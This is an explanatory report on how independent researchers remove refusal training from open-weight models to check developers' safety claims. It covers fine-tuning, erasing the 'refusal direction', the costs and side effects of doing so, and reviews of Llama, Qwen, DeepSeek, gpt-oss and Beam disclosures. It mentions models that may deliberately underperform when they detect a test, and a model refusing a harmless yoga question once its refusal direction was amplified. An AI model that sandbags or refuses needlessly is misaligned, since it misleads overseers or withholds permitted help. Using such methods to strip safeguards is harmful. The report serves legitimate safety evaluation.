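# Independent checks of open-weight safety claims by removing safeguards

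## What removing safeguards can and cannot show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, takes up 61 gibibytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. A closed model, such as OpenAI's o3, stays on its developer's computers, and the public can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

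Developers of both kinds of model add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They may filter hazardous material out of the training data, or run an external filter that blocks suspicious questions and answers. They usually also give the model refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers outside these companies have taken released models, removed the refusals and measured what the models then did. Their results bear on how much harm someone could do with a modified model, a question that developers otherwise answer themselves.

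### Why open weights permit the test

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an external filter gives no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, or by editing the weights directly. The result is a stripped model, a copy of the released model with its refusals removed. Since a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, before it is taught to refuse, the stripped copy should keep most of that knowledge.

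Outsiders can do none of this with a closed model. They cannot access its weights or internal states, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) notes, so they can only vary the prompts. Fine-tuning through an API, which some developers offer, is a partial exception, but the developer runs the training and can inspect the data. The developer can test any copy of its own model. OpenAI, for example, keeps a version of o3 without refusals for such comparisons, but the public sees only the results. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the hardware can repeat the developer's test or run a harder one. But once weights are public, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes.

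### Compliance and capability

Removing refusals changes a model's compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests it attempts to answer, whatever the quality of the answers. This is easily mistaken for a change in dangerous capability, which is how well the model can perform a hazardous task if it tries. For example, a small model with its refusals removed may answer every question about a pathogen fluently but wrongly, while a large model with its refusals intact may be able to answer correctly but decline every question.

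Researchers estimate dangerous capability with hazard evaluations, which test knowledge or skill relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. When the questions are openly hazardous, a model with good refusal training scores near zero whatever it knows, because the grader gives marks only for correct content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0.0, against roughly 20% for human experts, but that zero reflected only its refusals. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it outscored the experts. They attribute the rise partly to the missing refusals and partly to greater ability.

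Many hazard evaluations use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and models seldom refuse those. Dombrowski and colleagues use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions of this sort and take whichever answer letter the model rates most probable, so they get an answer even where the model would probably have refused. A model with its safeguards intact can do well on such a test. Of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran themselves, only the long-form questions drew substantial refusals, and in their cyber tests the released model never refused. A low score from an intact model is therefore ambiguous unless we know how often it refused, and a high score on harmless questions does not mean that its refusals have failed.

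Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what a model will actually deliver to a malicious user by multiplying its accuracy on the harmless questions by its compliance rate on openly dangerous ones. The product is near zero if either factor is, which suits their purpose, but a low product cannot by itself show whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. Reporting capability and compliance separately avoids this problem. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The bypass rate alone would not have shown whether the model was capable enough to matter.

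### What a developer may be claiming

"The model is safe to release" can mean at least three things, and the gpt-oss model card happens to contain all of them.

The most modest safety claim is that the released model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model avoided unsafe output on every item in the "illicit/violent" category of its standard test, and on about 82% of the items in the same category of a harder one. The way to test such a claim is to measure how often the released model complies, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. A stripped copy's compliance does not contradict the developer's claim about the original. It does make the claim less relevant, because refusal rates describe the model as released and a determined attacker will use a modified one. Wallace and colleagues make this criticism of earlier open-weight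 releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning.

A worst-case claim is about the most harm a model could enable after someone modifies it. OpenAI claims that even an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss stays below "High", a level in the company's own risk framework. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful uplift towards creating known threats, where uplift is the improvement over what they could do without the model. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers might justify such claims, calls this an inability argument: the model is too weak to be dangerous even with its weights published and every restriction removed. The argument has four conditions, which can fail separately. Testers must think of the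 harmful strategies that real attackers would think of. They must devise proxy tasks, which are feasible tests that a model must be able to pass if it can carry out those strategies. The model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them, and the fine-tuning must be of a kind that reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The relevant evidence is therefore the capability of modified copies. A stripped model's compliance rate serves only to check that refusals are no longer lowering its score, so a rate of 100% does not contradict a worst-case claim.

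Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what is already available. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most of its tests some existing open model already scored at or near the same level. Checking such a claim requires running the same tests on the new model and existing open models, with refusals removed from each. A marginal-risk claim can be true of a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already available. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could make open models highly dangerous even if no single release adds much.

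### The lower-bound argument

Ability is inferred from a benchmark score, not measured directly, as Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*. Treating the score as evidence of ability assumes some view of what ability is. For worst-case claims, the inference is simple enough to write in symbols.

Let *M* be the highest capability that a stated adversary could reach with the model, and let *T* be the threshold of danger, both on the scale of some hazard evaluation. The worst-case claim is then *M* < *T*. The adversary has to be a stated one because an attacker with unlimited means could train a new model from nothing, and *M* would have no connection with the release; OpenAI's imagined attacker is well funded but cannot do that. Now *M* is a maximum over everything this adversary might try, which includes every kind of fine-tuning, every supporting tool and every way of prompting. An outsider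 tries some of these things and gets a best score of *s*. The best result from part of a set cannot exceed the best result from the whole of it, so

*s* ≤ *M*.

If *s* is above *T*, then *M* is too, and the worst-case claim is false. A value of *s* below *T* is consistent with the claim but does not establish it, because *M* may be anywhere from *s* upwards, including above *T*.

Barnett and Thiergart make this point about AI evaluations in general, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, make the same point about searching for bad behaviour with prompts alone. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how far a score can fall short of the maximum. In an early benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the test cases for one class of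 software flaw. With better supporting software in a later project, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

The early test lacked elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through training, tools or prompting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop. A newer worry is that the model may deliberately underperform. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Mahran proves, within a formal model of testing, that no behavioural test can expose a system that exactly imitates a weaker one. Like poor elicitation,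 deliberate underperformance lowers *s*, but *s* ≤ *M* still holds.

A score below the threshold is some evidence for the developer's claim, and how strong it is depends on how likely the outsider would have been to succeed if the claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried attempt would miss a real breach of the threshold nine times in ten. Its failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1/0.9, or only about 1.1. A campaign thorough enough to miss only one breach in five would multiply them by 5. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, that one should test a safety-critical system under stresses at least as great as those it will meet in use. An outsider with a fraction of the adversary's resources falls well short of that standard, so their failure is correspondingly weak evidence for the claim.

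### An example with invented numbers

Consider an example with made-up figures. A developer claims that no modified version of its model would reach 60 on a hazard evaluation (*T* = 60). An outsider tests the model as released and gets a score of 5. Removing the refusals raises the score to 45, and training the stripped model further on the subject of the test raises it to 58.

The released model's score of 5 reflects its refusals. All the scores are lower bounds on *M*, but only the highest is useful, and it shows that *M* is at least 58. This does not contradict the developer's worst-case claim, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, because the margin below the threshold of 60 is now 2 points, compared with 55 for the released model. Further training added 13 points after the model had already lost its refusals, so refusals were not the only thing holding the score down, and there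 is no particular reason to think that improvement ends at 58. If another team reaches 63, the claim is false by the developer's own threshold. A lower result, such as 52, would not change the bound of 58.

Marginal-risk claims cannot be checked in the same way. They concern the difference between the new model's maximum capability and that of the best older model. Testing gives only a lower bound on each maximum, and subtracting one lower bound from another does not bound the difference. The results can still be useful if the direction of the error is known. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for its biology comparison but not the rival open models, so the rivals' true maxima could only be higher than their scores. Where a rival still scored close to gpt-oss, the result supports OpenAI's marginal-risk claim but does not settle it, because gpt-oss's true maximum might also be higher than its score.

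### Noise, leaked questions and weak proxies

The inequality *s* ≤ *M* holds exactly only if the test is perfect and the outsider uses no means beyond the adversary's. Real scores carry random error, and Wallace and colleagues report margins several percentage points wide on some of their tests. If the invented score of 58 had a margin of 4 points either way, the true figure could be 62. With the same margin, a measured 62 would not reliably refute the claim. Picking the best of several versions makes the error worse, because the top score is partly luck. An outsider who trains ten versions and reports the best should therefore test it again on new questions.

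Leaked test items damage the argument more than poor elicitation does, because they bias the result in the opposite direction. If a model was trained on the questions or can look up the answers on the web, *s* may exceed anything the model could do on an unfamiliar problem, and a true claim may appear false. OpenAI blocked websites that carried solutions, and it reported no scores for its cyber-trained model on two sets of hacking problems that had been in the training material. After comments from outside reviewers, it also added a biology test on laboratory procedures that experts had written for the test and that were not available online. An outsider who trains a stripped model on the subject of a test needs to take the same care.

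The hardest proviso concerns the proxies. Nobody can measure directly whether a model would help to cause a disaster, so *M* and *T* are scores on substitute tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because they leave out the mess of real work, but can also understate it because a model may fail through a refusal or a technical fault unrelated to that ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyber attacks, counts proxy tasks as adequate if failing them implies that the corresponding danger is of no concern. This is the right standard for a developer who wants to argue from a low score to safety. An outsider who wants to argue from a high score to danger needs tasks that a model can pass only if it is able to do harm, and proxy tasks often lack that property. Wallace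 and colleagues say that a poor result on their cyber tests strongly suggests that a model lacks necessary skills, but a good one does not guarantee that it has reached "High". An outsider's 63 would therefore refute the claim that no modified version reaches 60, and with it any argument for safety that rested on that claim, but it would not establish whether the model was dangerous.

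## What developers said before release

An outsider can refute a developer's safety claim only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. The outsider has to know which test the model took, what score would have counted as dangerous, and whether the tested version still refused harmful requests. OpenAI provided most of this information for gpt-oss. Other developers of open-weight models have generally provided less, and their claims differ so much in kind that test results from a model with its safeguards removed could refute one company's claim but be irrelevant to another's.

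### Llama 2

In 2023 Meta published Llama 2 in two forms. The pretrained models were trained only to continue text, while the Chat models were trained further for dialogue, which included learning to refuse. Meta's safety evidence, reported in *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), mostly concerns the Chat models. Three human raters judged each of their answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the majority decided whether the answer broke Meta's guidelines. The Chat models broke them about as often as competing models, or less often. This is a claim about refusals, and *LLAMA 2* cautions that the content standards behind the ratings probably favoured Meta's own models.

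Meta wrote much less about weapons. It ran specific tests of whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that "findings on these topics were marginal and were mitigated". The paper's account of its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, does not describe these tests or give their results. More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming overall. Their listed specialisms range from election fraud to creative writing and include cybersecurity, but not biology or chemistry.

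"Marginal" could mean that the models gave little useful help, or that they added little to what a person could find elsewhere. Meta used the red-teamers' findings in further safety training, so "mitigated" presumably means that Meta taught the Chat models to refuse. Removing the refusals would also remove that mitigation, so "marginal" is the only part of the statement that applies to a stripped copy. Since the paper attaches no score to the word, it seems impossible to say what a stripped Llama 2 would have to do to disprove it.

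Meta's other red-teaming figures also concern refusals. Touvron and colleagues tracked how many successful attack prompts a tester could write in an hour, and for the smallest model the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. It published the pretrained models, which had not been trained to refuse, alongside the Chat models. An attacker therefore did not need to remove safeguards, although a pretrained model follows instructions poorly until someone trains it further.

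### Llama 3

Meta ran two trials with people, a direct way to measure uplift, before it released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama team, 2024) summarises both trials, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the one on cyber attacks in more detail.

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the cyber trial, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B. Each volunteer's first hour served as the comparison, since there was no separate control group. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack people finished and measured how long each phase took.

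With the model, novices finished 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts finished 6% fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of a challenge, with or without the model.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible, which goes further than their data. The trial is decent evidence against dramatic uplift but weak evidence against anything smaller. Individual results varied so widely that, by the team's own account, it could have detected only large effects, and a 22% gain is roughly what moderate uplift for novices might look like. The fixed order of the sessions also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Practice in the first hour may have made the model seem more helpful than it was, but some volunteers may have felt rushed in the second session or hesitated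 to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have had the opposite effect.

Meta's trial on chemical and biological weapons had a control group. Teams of two, some with no formal scientific training and others with a moderate amount, spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama 3 model connected to web search, a code interpreter and a library of several hundred scientific papers, which was a fair amount of elicitation for 2024. Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and probability of success, using a Delphi process (a structured way of reconciling expert judgements) to limit individual bias. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to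 the danger of such attacks.

It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but it gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so readers cannot work out how large an uplift the trial might have missed. It also does not specify whether the model still refused requests. If it did, the refusals may have hindered the teams, and the result would tell us little about a copy with its safeguards removed.

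The same doubt applies to the cyber trial. Wan and colleagues present its results as risk "without guardrail mitigations", but they do not mention removing the refusal training from the model the volunteers used, and the guardrails that Meta released with the paper are external filters.

Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" Llama 3, a version without safety tuning, in a phishing simulation so that refusals would not obscure its ability. Each model tried to persuade a victim, played by another language model, to compromise their own security. Human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. An automated judge also found Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B at getting victims to comply. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already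 available.

This is a claim about marginal risk, and the design suits it. The rival models probably kept their refusals, which could only have lowered their scores, and two of them still did better. The evidence is limited in other respects, because the human graders saw only ten conversations per model and real people may be harder or easier to fool than simulated ones. Still, an outsider who removes Llama 3's safeguards would have a model close to the version Meta tested, so their results would be comparable.

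Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could hack a computer unaided. In 85 runs, the model surveyed the target network competently but never exploited a weakness. Wan and colleagues rated the risk as low but added that fine-tuning or better supporting software might improve the results, so their rating is not a worst-case claim. Meta's red team also concentrated on prompt attacks, which it thought were more likely in the real world.

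### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the FAR.AI audit

In 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI compared what leading AI companies had disclosed about dangerous capabilities (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*). The paper uses "pre-mitigation" for a model that refuses nothing and "post-mitigation" for one with its safeguards in place.

The audit found only a cursory safety evaluation for Alibaba's Qwen-2. It showed that the model seldom complied with requests relating to crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. This is a claim about refusals, and none of the categories covers weapons. The audit found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3. It doesn't discuss Qwen 2.5, which succeeded Qwen-2, or DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, so it doesn't show what the two companies said about those later models.

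If a developer made no safety claim before release, the score of a copy with its safeguards removed is a first public measurement of what the model can do. Publishing the weights may imply that the developer judged it safe to do so, but a score cannot refute that judgement unless it came with a test or a threshold.

The American companies differed in what they tested and disclosed. Bowen and colleagues praise OpenAI for testing its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models but did not specify how often that version refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues are harsher on Meta, describing its disclosure about chemical and biological risks as a single vague statement. They overlook the six-hour trial that Meta had described in its Llama 3 paper, but their complaint still holds because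 Meta did not specify there whether the model was tested with its refusals in place. They also found that some models Meta had described as lacking guardrails still refused requests.

They argue for testing both versions because each result changes what the other means. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through an API, but its weights should stay private. If a model has weak refusals but no dangerous capabilities, releasing it may be acceptable, though the developer will need better safeguards for its next, more capable model.

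The researchers measured both knowledge and compliance in closed models. They tested knowledge with about 400 harmless multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). To test compliance, they had the questions rewritten as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on the multiple-choice questions. The knowledge test alone would have made o1 look similar to GPT-4o, and the compliance test alone would have made it look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

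Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals is useful even if a model cannot do harm, because it shows whether the safeguards will be adequate once a more capable model needs them. This is persuasive for a company that sells access through an API. For open weights, the test without refusals matters far more, but it is still not a worst-case test because it leaves out the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

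### Beam

Developers now publish much more about safety. Reflection AI, an American company, released the weights of its 501-billion-parameter model Beam on 16 October 2026, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Meta had released a larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, the day before. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) devotes about forty pages to safety.

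Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. "Limited" means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, a term Reflection uses.

Most of the support comes from comparisons with other open-weight models. On practical questions about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the thirteen models in the biology tests, but only 0.3 points above the next. On WMDP's chemistry questions it scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. On 50 hacking challenges it did better than the other Western open models but worse than the leading open models. An outside firm, Irregular, found that Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual cyber tasks, depending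 on the category, and completed none of the long, realistic scenarios.

These results fit the claim reasonably well, but the baseline models are very capable. A score of 31% on the pathogen questions would have beaten the median expert, and all thirteen models scored at least 48%.

Reflection measured refusals in the full Beam model, in two copies compressed to save memory, and in Beam with web search or with hostile instructions from an app's developer. The full model declined or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests, and the compressed copies were within one percentage point of that. In the report's accounts of its biological, chemical and cyber tests, Reflection does not mention any copy that had its refusals removed or was given additional hazardous training.

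This probably makes little difference to the knowledge tests. Beam refused only 4.9% of a set of free-response biology questions, and leaving those refusals out raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. It could matter much more in Reflection's trial with people. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but most of that gap came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection sees a slight safety advantage for Beam and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

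Refusals could also explain the gap. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65% and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. If Beam refused to answer trial users where Kimi gave advice, Beam without its safeguards might have been as helpful as Kimi. The report does not give the number of refusals in the trial.

The conclusion about uplift is weak for a different reason, because ten people are too few to reveal rare successes. If one novice in twenty could produce a good plan with Beam's help, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and even that success rate would be alarming here. The trial also had no baseline, since everyone in it used AI. This matters less because scores could not go below zero, so an average of 0.4 leaves little room for uplift among these ten people.

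Reflection may have made no worst-case claim because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges, it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model could do after realistic tampering. But this does not explain why Reflection did not run the simpler test of repeating the trial with a copy that does not refuse.

### What would contradict each statement

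Meta's and Reflection's main claims are comparative, and none of these statements is a worst-case claim like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss. A stripped copy that scores highly on a hazard evaluation therefore does not by itself contradict either company. It would have to beat the relevant baseline, which was the internet in Meta's two trials and other available models in Meta's phishing test and Reflection's ratings. It would still be fair to use a stripped copy for that comparison, because both companies drew conclusions about the effect of releasing a model, and releasing the weights lets people remove the refusals.

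| Model | Statement | Kind of claim | Refusals in the tested version | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Breaks guidelines no more often than competing models | Refusal | Present | More violations than competitors by the released model |
| Llama 2 | Weapons findings "marginal" and "mitigated" | Unclear | Not stated | Nothing definite |
| Llama 3 405B | No significant uplift in cyber attacks | Marginal risk, against the internet | Probably present | A larger trial that finds uplift |
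| Llama 3 | Low risk of adding to chemical or biological danger | Marginal risk, against the internet | Not stated | A trial in which teams with the model clearly beat teams without it |
| Llama 3 | No greater phishing risk than available models | Marginal risk, against other models | Absent | A stripped copy that clearly outperforms stripped rivals |
| Qwen-2 | Seldom complies with requests in four harmful categories | Refusal | Present | High compliance by the released model |
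| DeepSeek-V3 | No safety evaluation | None | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Beam | Declines or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests | Refusal | Present | A much lower rate for the released model on the same test |
| Beam | "Limited" risk in four areas | Marginal risk, against other open models | Apparently present | A stripped copy that clearly outperforms stripped rivals |

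## How refusals are removed, and whether removal damages the model

Most of the comparisons that could contradict Meta or Reflection need a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Researchers use this copy's score to estimate what the original could do if it never refused. If removing the refusals also makes the model worse at biology or programming, the copy scores too low and the original looks safer than it is.

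Che and colleagues recommend changing a model's weights to evaluate it, partly because the success of some weight-changing attacks correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks they had held back for comparison. Testing a modified copy may therefore give evaluators some warning of attacks they have not tried.

### Why fine-tuning works

Refusal training uses far fewer examples than the original training that gave the model its knowledge, and it mostly adds a habit of declining requests that look harmful. A little further training on answers instead of refusals is enough to replace that habit.

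Several findings support the view that refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites evidence that safety training in ordinary chat models mainly affects the first few words of a reply, where the model begins either to apologise or to help. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews research in which training against toxic output taught a model to bypass its toxic capability but did not remove it. (Abliteration is a nickname for editing refusals out of a model's weights.) Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals by accident. That would be odd if refusal training had erased the dangerous knowledge, since harmless examples could not put it back.

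In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of the 783 harmful requests in a test the team had written, and the fine-tuned copy refused 5. On a published set of 520 requests, the copy also refused 5, or about 1%. A person read every answer the copy gave in the team's own test, so that count does not depend only on software that looks for stock refusal phrases.

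The price of removing refusals soon fell much further. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported removing them from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and newer methods cut the time to about 30 minutes. At that price, a developer cannot reasonably leave copies without refusals out of a worst-case claim by arguing that attackers could not afford to make them.

These figures measure only refusals, and Volkov warns that a copy with a high compliance rate may still write gibberish. His own copies' answers looked reasonable on inspection, but he left measuring their quality to a later version of the paper.

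### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove refusals without fine-tuning. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 13 chat models, the researchers found one direction in this space that largely governed whether the model refused.

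When the researchers erased the activations' component along the refusal direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they increased that component, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

A toy model with only two numbers in its activations shows what the erasure does. Let the horizontal axis represent the subject of a request and the vertical axis the tendency to refuse it. A harmful chemistry question produces the vector (3, 4), whose vertical component is (0, 4). Subtracting that component gives

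(3, 4) − (0, 4) = (3, 0).

The subtraction leaves the subject at 3 and reduces the tendency to refuse to zero. Arditi and colleagues built the same kind of subtraction into a model's weights, producing a stripped model. For a model with 70 billion weights, the computing cost less than $5.

The toy model also shows how removal could do damage. Subject and refusal lie at right angles, so erasing one leaves the other unchanged. But suppose some skill needed for hard arithmetic lies along the diagonal (1, 1). The same subtraction turns this vector into (1, 0), and its length falls from about 1.41 to 1, a loss of nearly 30% of the signal. A real model could resemble either case, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge they do not know what their direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

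### Scores on general knowledge

Researchers check for this damage by testing the model on harmless questions before and after its refusals are removed. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects.

Refusals can be removed with little damage to the model, but a poorly chosen removal can damage it and still leave many refusals in place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 2%, while its MMLU score fell by only half a point. They also tried two other candidate directions that their selection procedure had rejected, and both lowered the MMLU score by at least 2.5 points. One of them also lowered the model's score on a set of science questions from 52.4% to 32.8% and left more than half of the refusals in place.

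*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The largest change was a loss of 2.1 points, in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. With 1,000 questions, a score of about 75% has a margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, although using the same questions both times makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Erasing a random direction from the same model changed its score by only 0.1 points, so part of the loss may be real. Llama 3.1 8B gained half a point, where Wang and colleagues had found a loss of half a point, but neither change means much.

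The table sets these results beside those of Lermen and colleagues for Llama 2 and Arditi and colleagues for Llama 3.

| Model | What researchers did | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Fine-tuned it | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62 | 63 |
| Llama 3 70B | Erased the refusal direction | General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Erased the refusal direction | School mathematics | 91.2 | 90.8 |
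| Llama 3 70B | Erased the refusal direction | Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Erased the refusal direction | General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Erased the refusal direction | General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.7 | 72.6 |

TruthfulQA is the exception among the Llama 3 results. Arditi and colleagues found that scores on it consistently fell, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each of five families. They note that its questions cover topics close to those models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The models without refusals may repeat falsehoods more readily without having lost knowledge. But the result suggests that side effects may be concentrated near the subjects a model used to refuse, which are the subjects hazard evaluations test.

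Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage, because the model only has to pick a letter. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) argues that multi-step arithmetic is more sensitive, since a small disturbance early on can lead to a wrong final answer. If removal lowered a model's reliability from 99% to 97% per step, its accuracy on one-step questions would barely change, but its chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake would fall from 82% to 54%.

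Dombrowski and colleagues graded written replies to harmless questions and found that fine-tuning typically lowered their scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, whereas erasing the refusal direction made little difference. Volkov saw minimal loss from either method, but he used a shortened set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, so the good scores of fine-tuned Llama models do not show that their longer answers were equally good.

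### Reasoning models

The evidence is less comforting for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues erased refusal directions from four of them: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Refusals fell sharply. For example, gpt-oss-20b went from refusing 93% of a test set that included borderline requests to refusing 3.5% or 7%, depending on which of two versions of the direction they erased.

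The models also became worse at harmless tasks. The team tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A model that had scored 60% would then score between 42% and 57%.

Erasing one version of the refusal direction raised the share of answers to harmful requests that gpt-oss-20b failed to finish from 2.4% to 39.9%. The model sometimes repeated itself endlessly or produced gibberish, although the answers it finished were almost all highly compliant. Erasing the other version raised the failure rate only to 4.1%, and the benchmark losses come from this version. The most severe damage was in one stripped variant of DeepSeek-R1, which lost its reasoning.

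Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the decision to refuse often formed gradually over the chain of thought. If the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to reason about policies and mathematics, this would be the diagonal case in the toy example.

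But the choice of test may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-8B is also one of the six models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, where its MMLU score rose slightly after removal. That test did not allow a chain of thought. When the same model used long chains of reasoning, it did worse on at least one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' three tests. The two teams did not change the model in exactly the same way, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an outsider who checked for damage with MMLU alone could easily have missed the loss.

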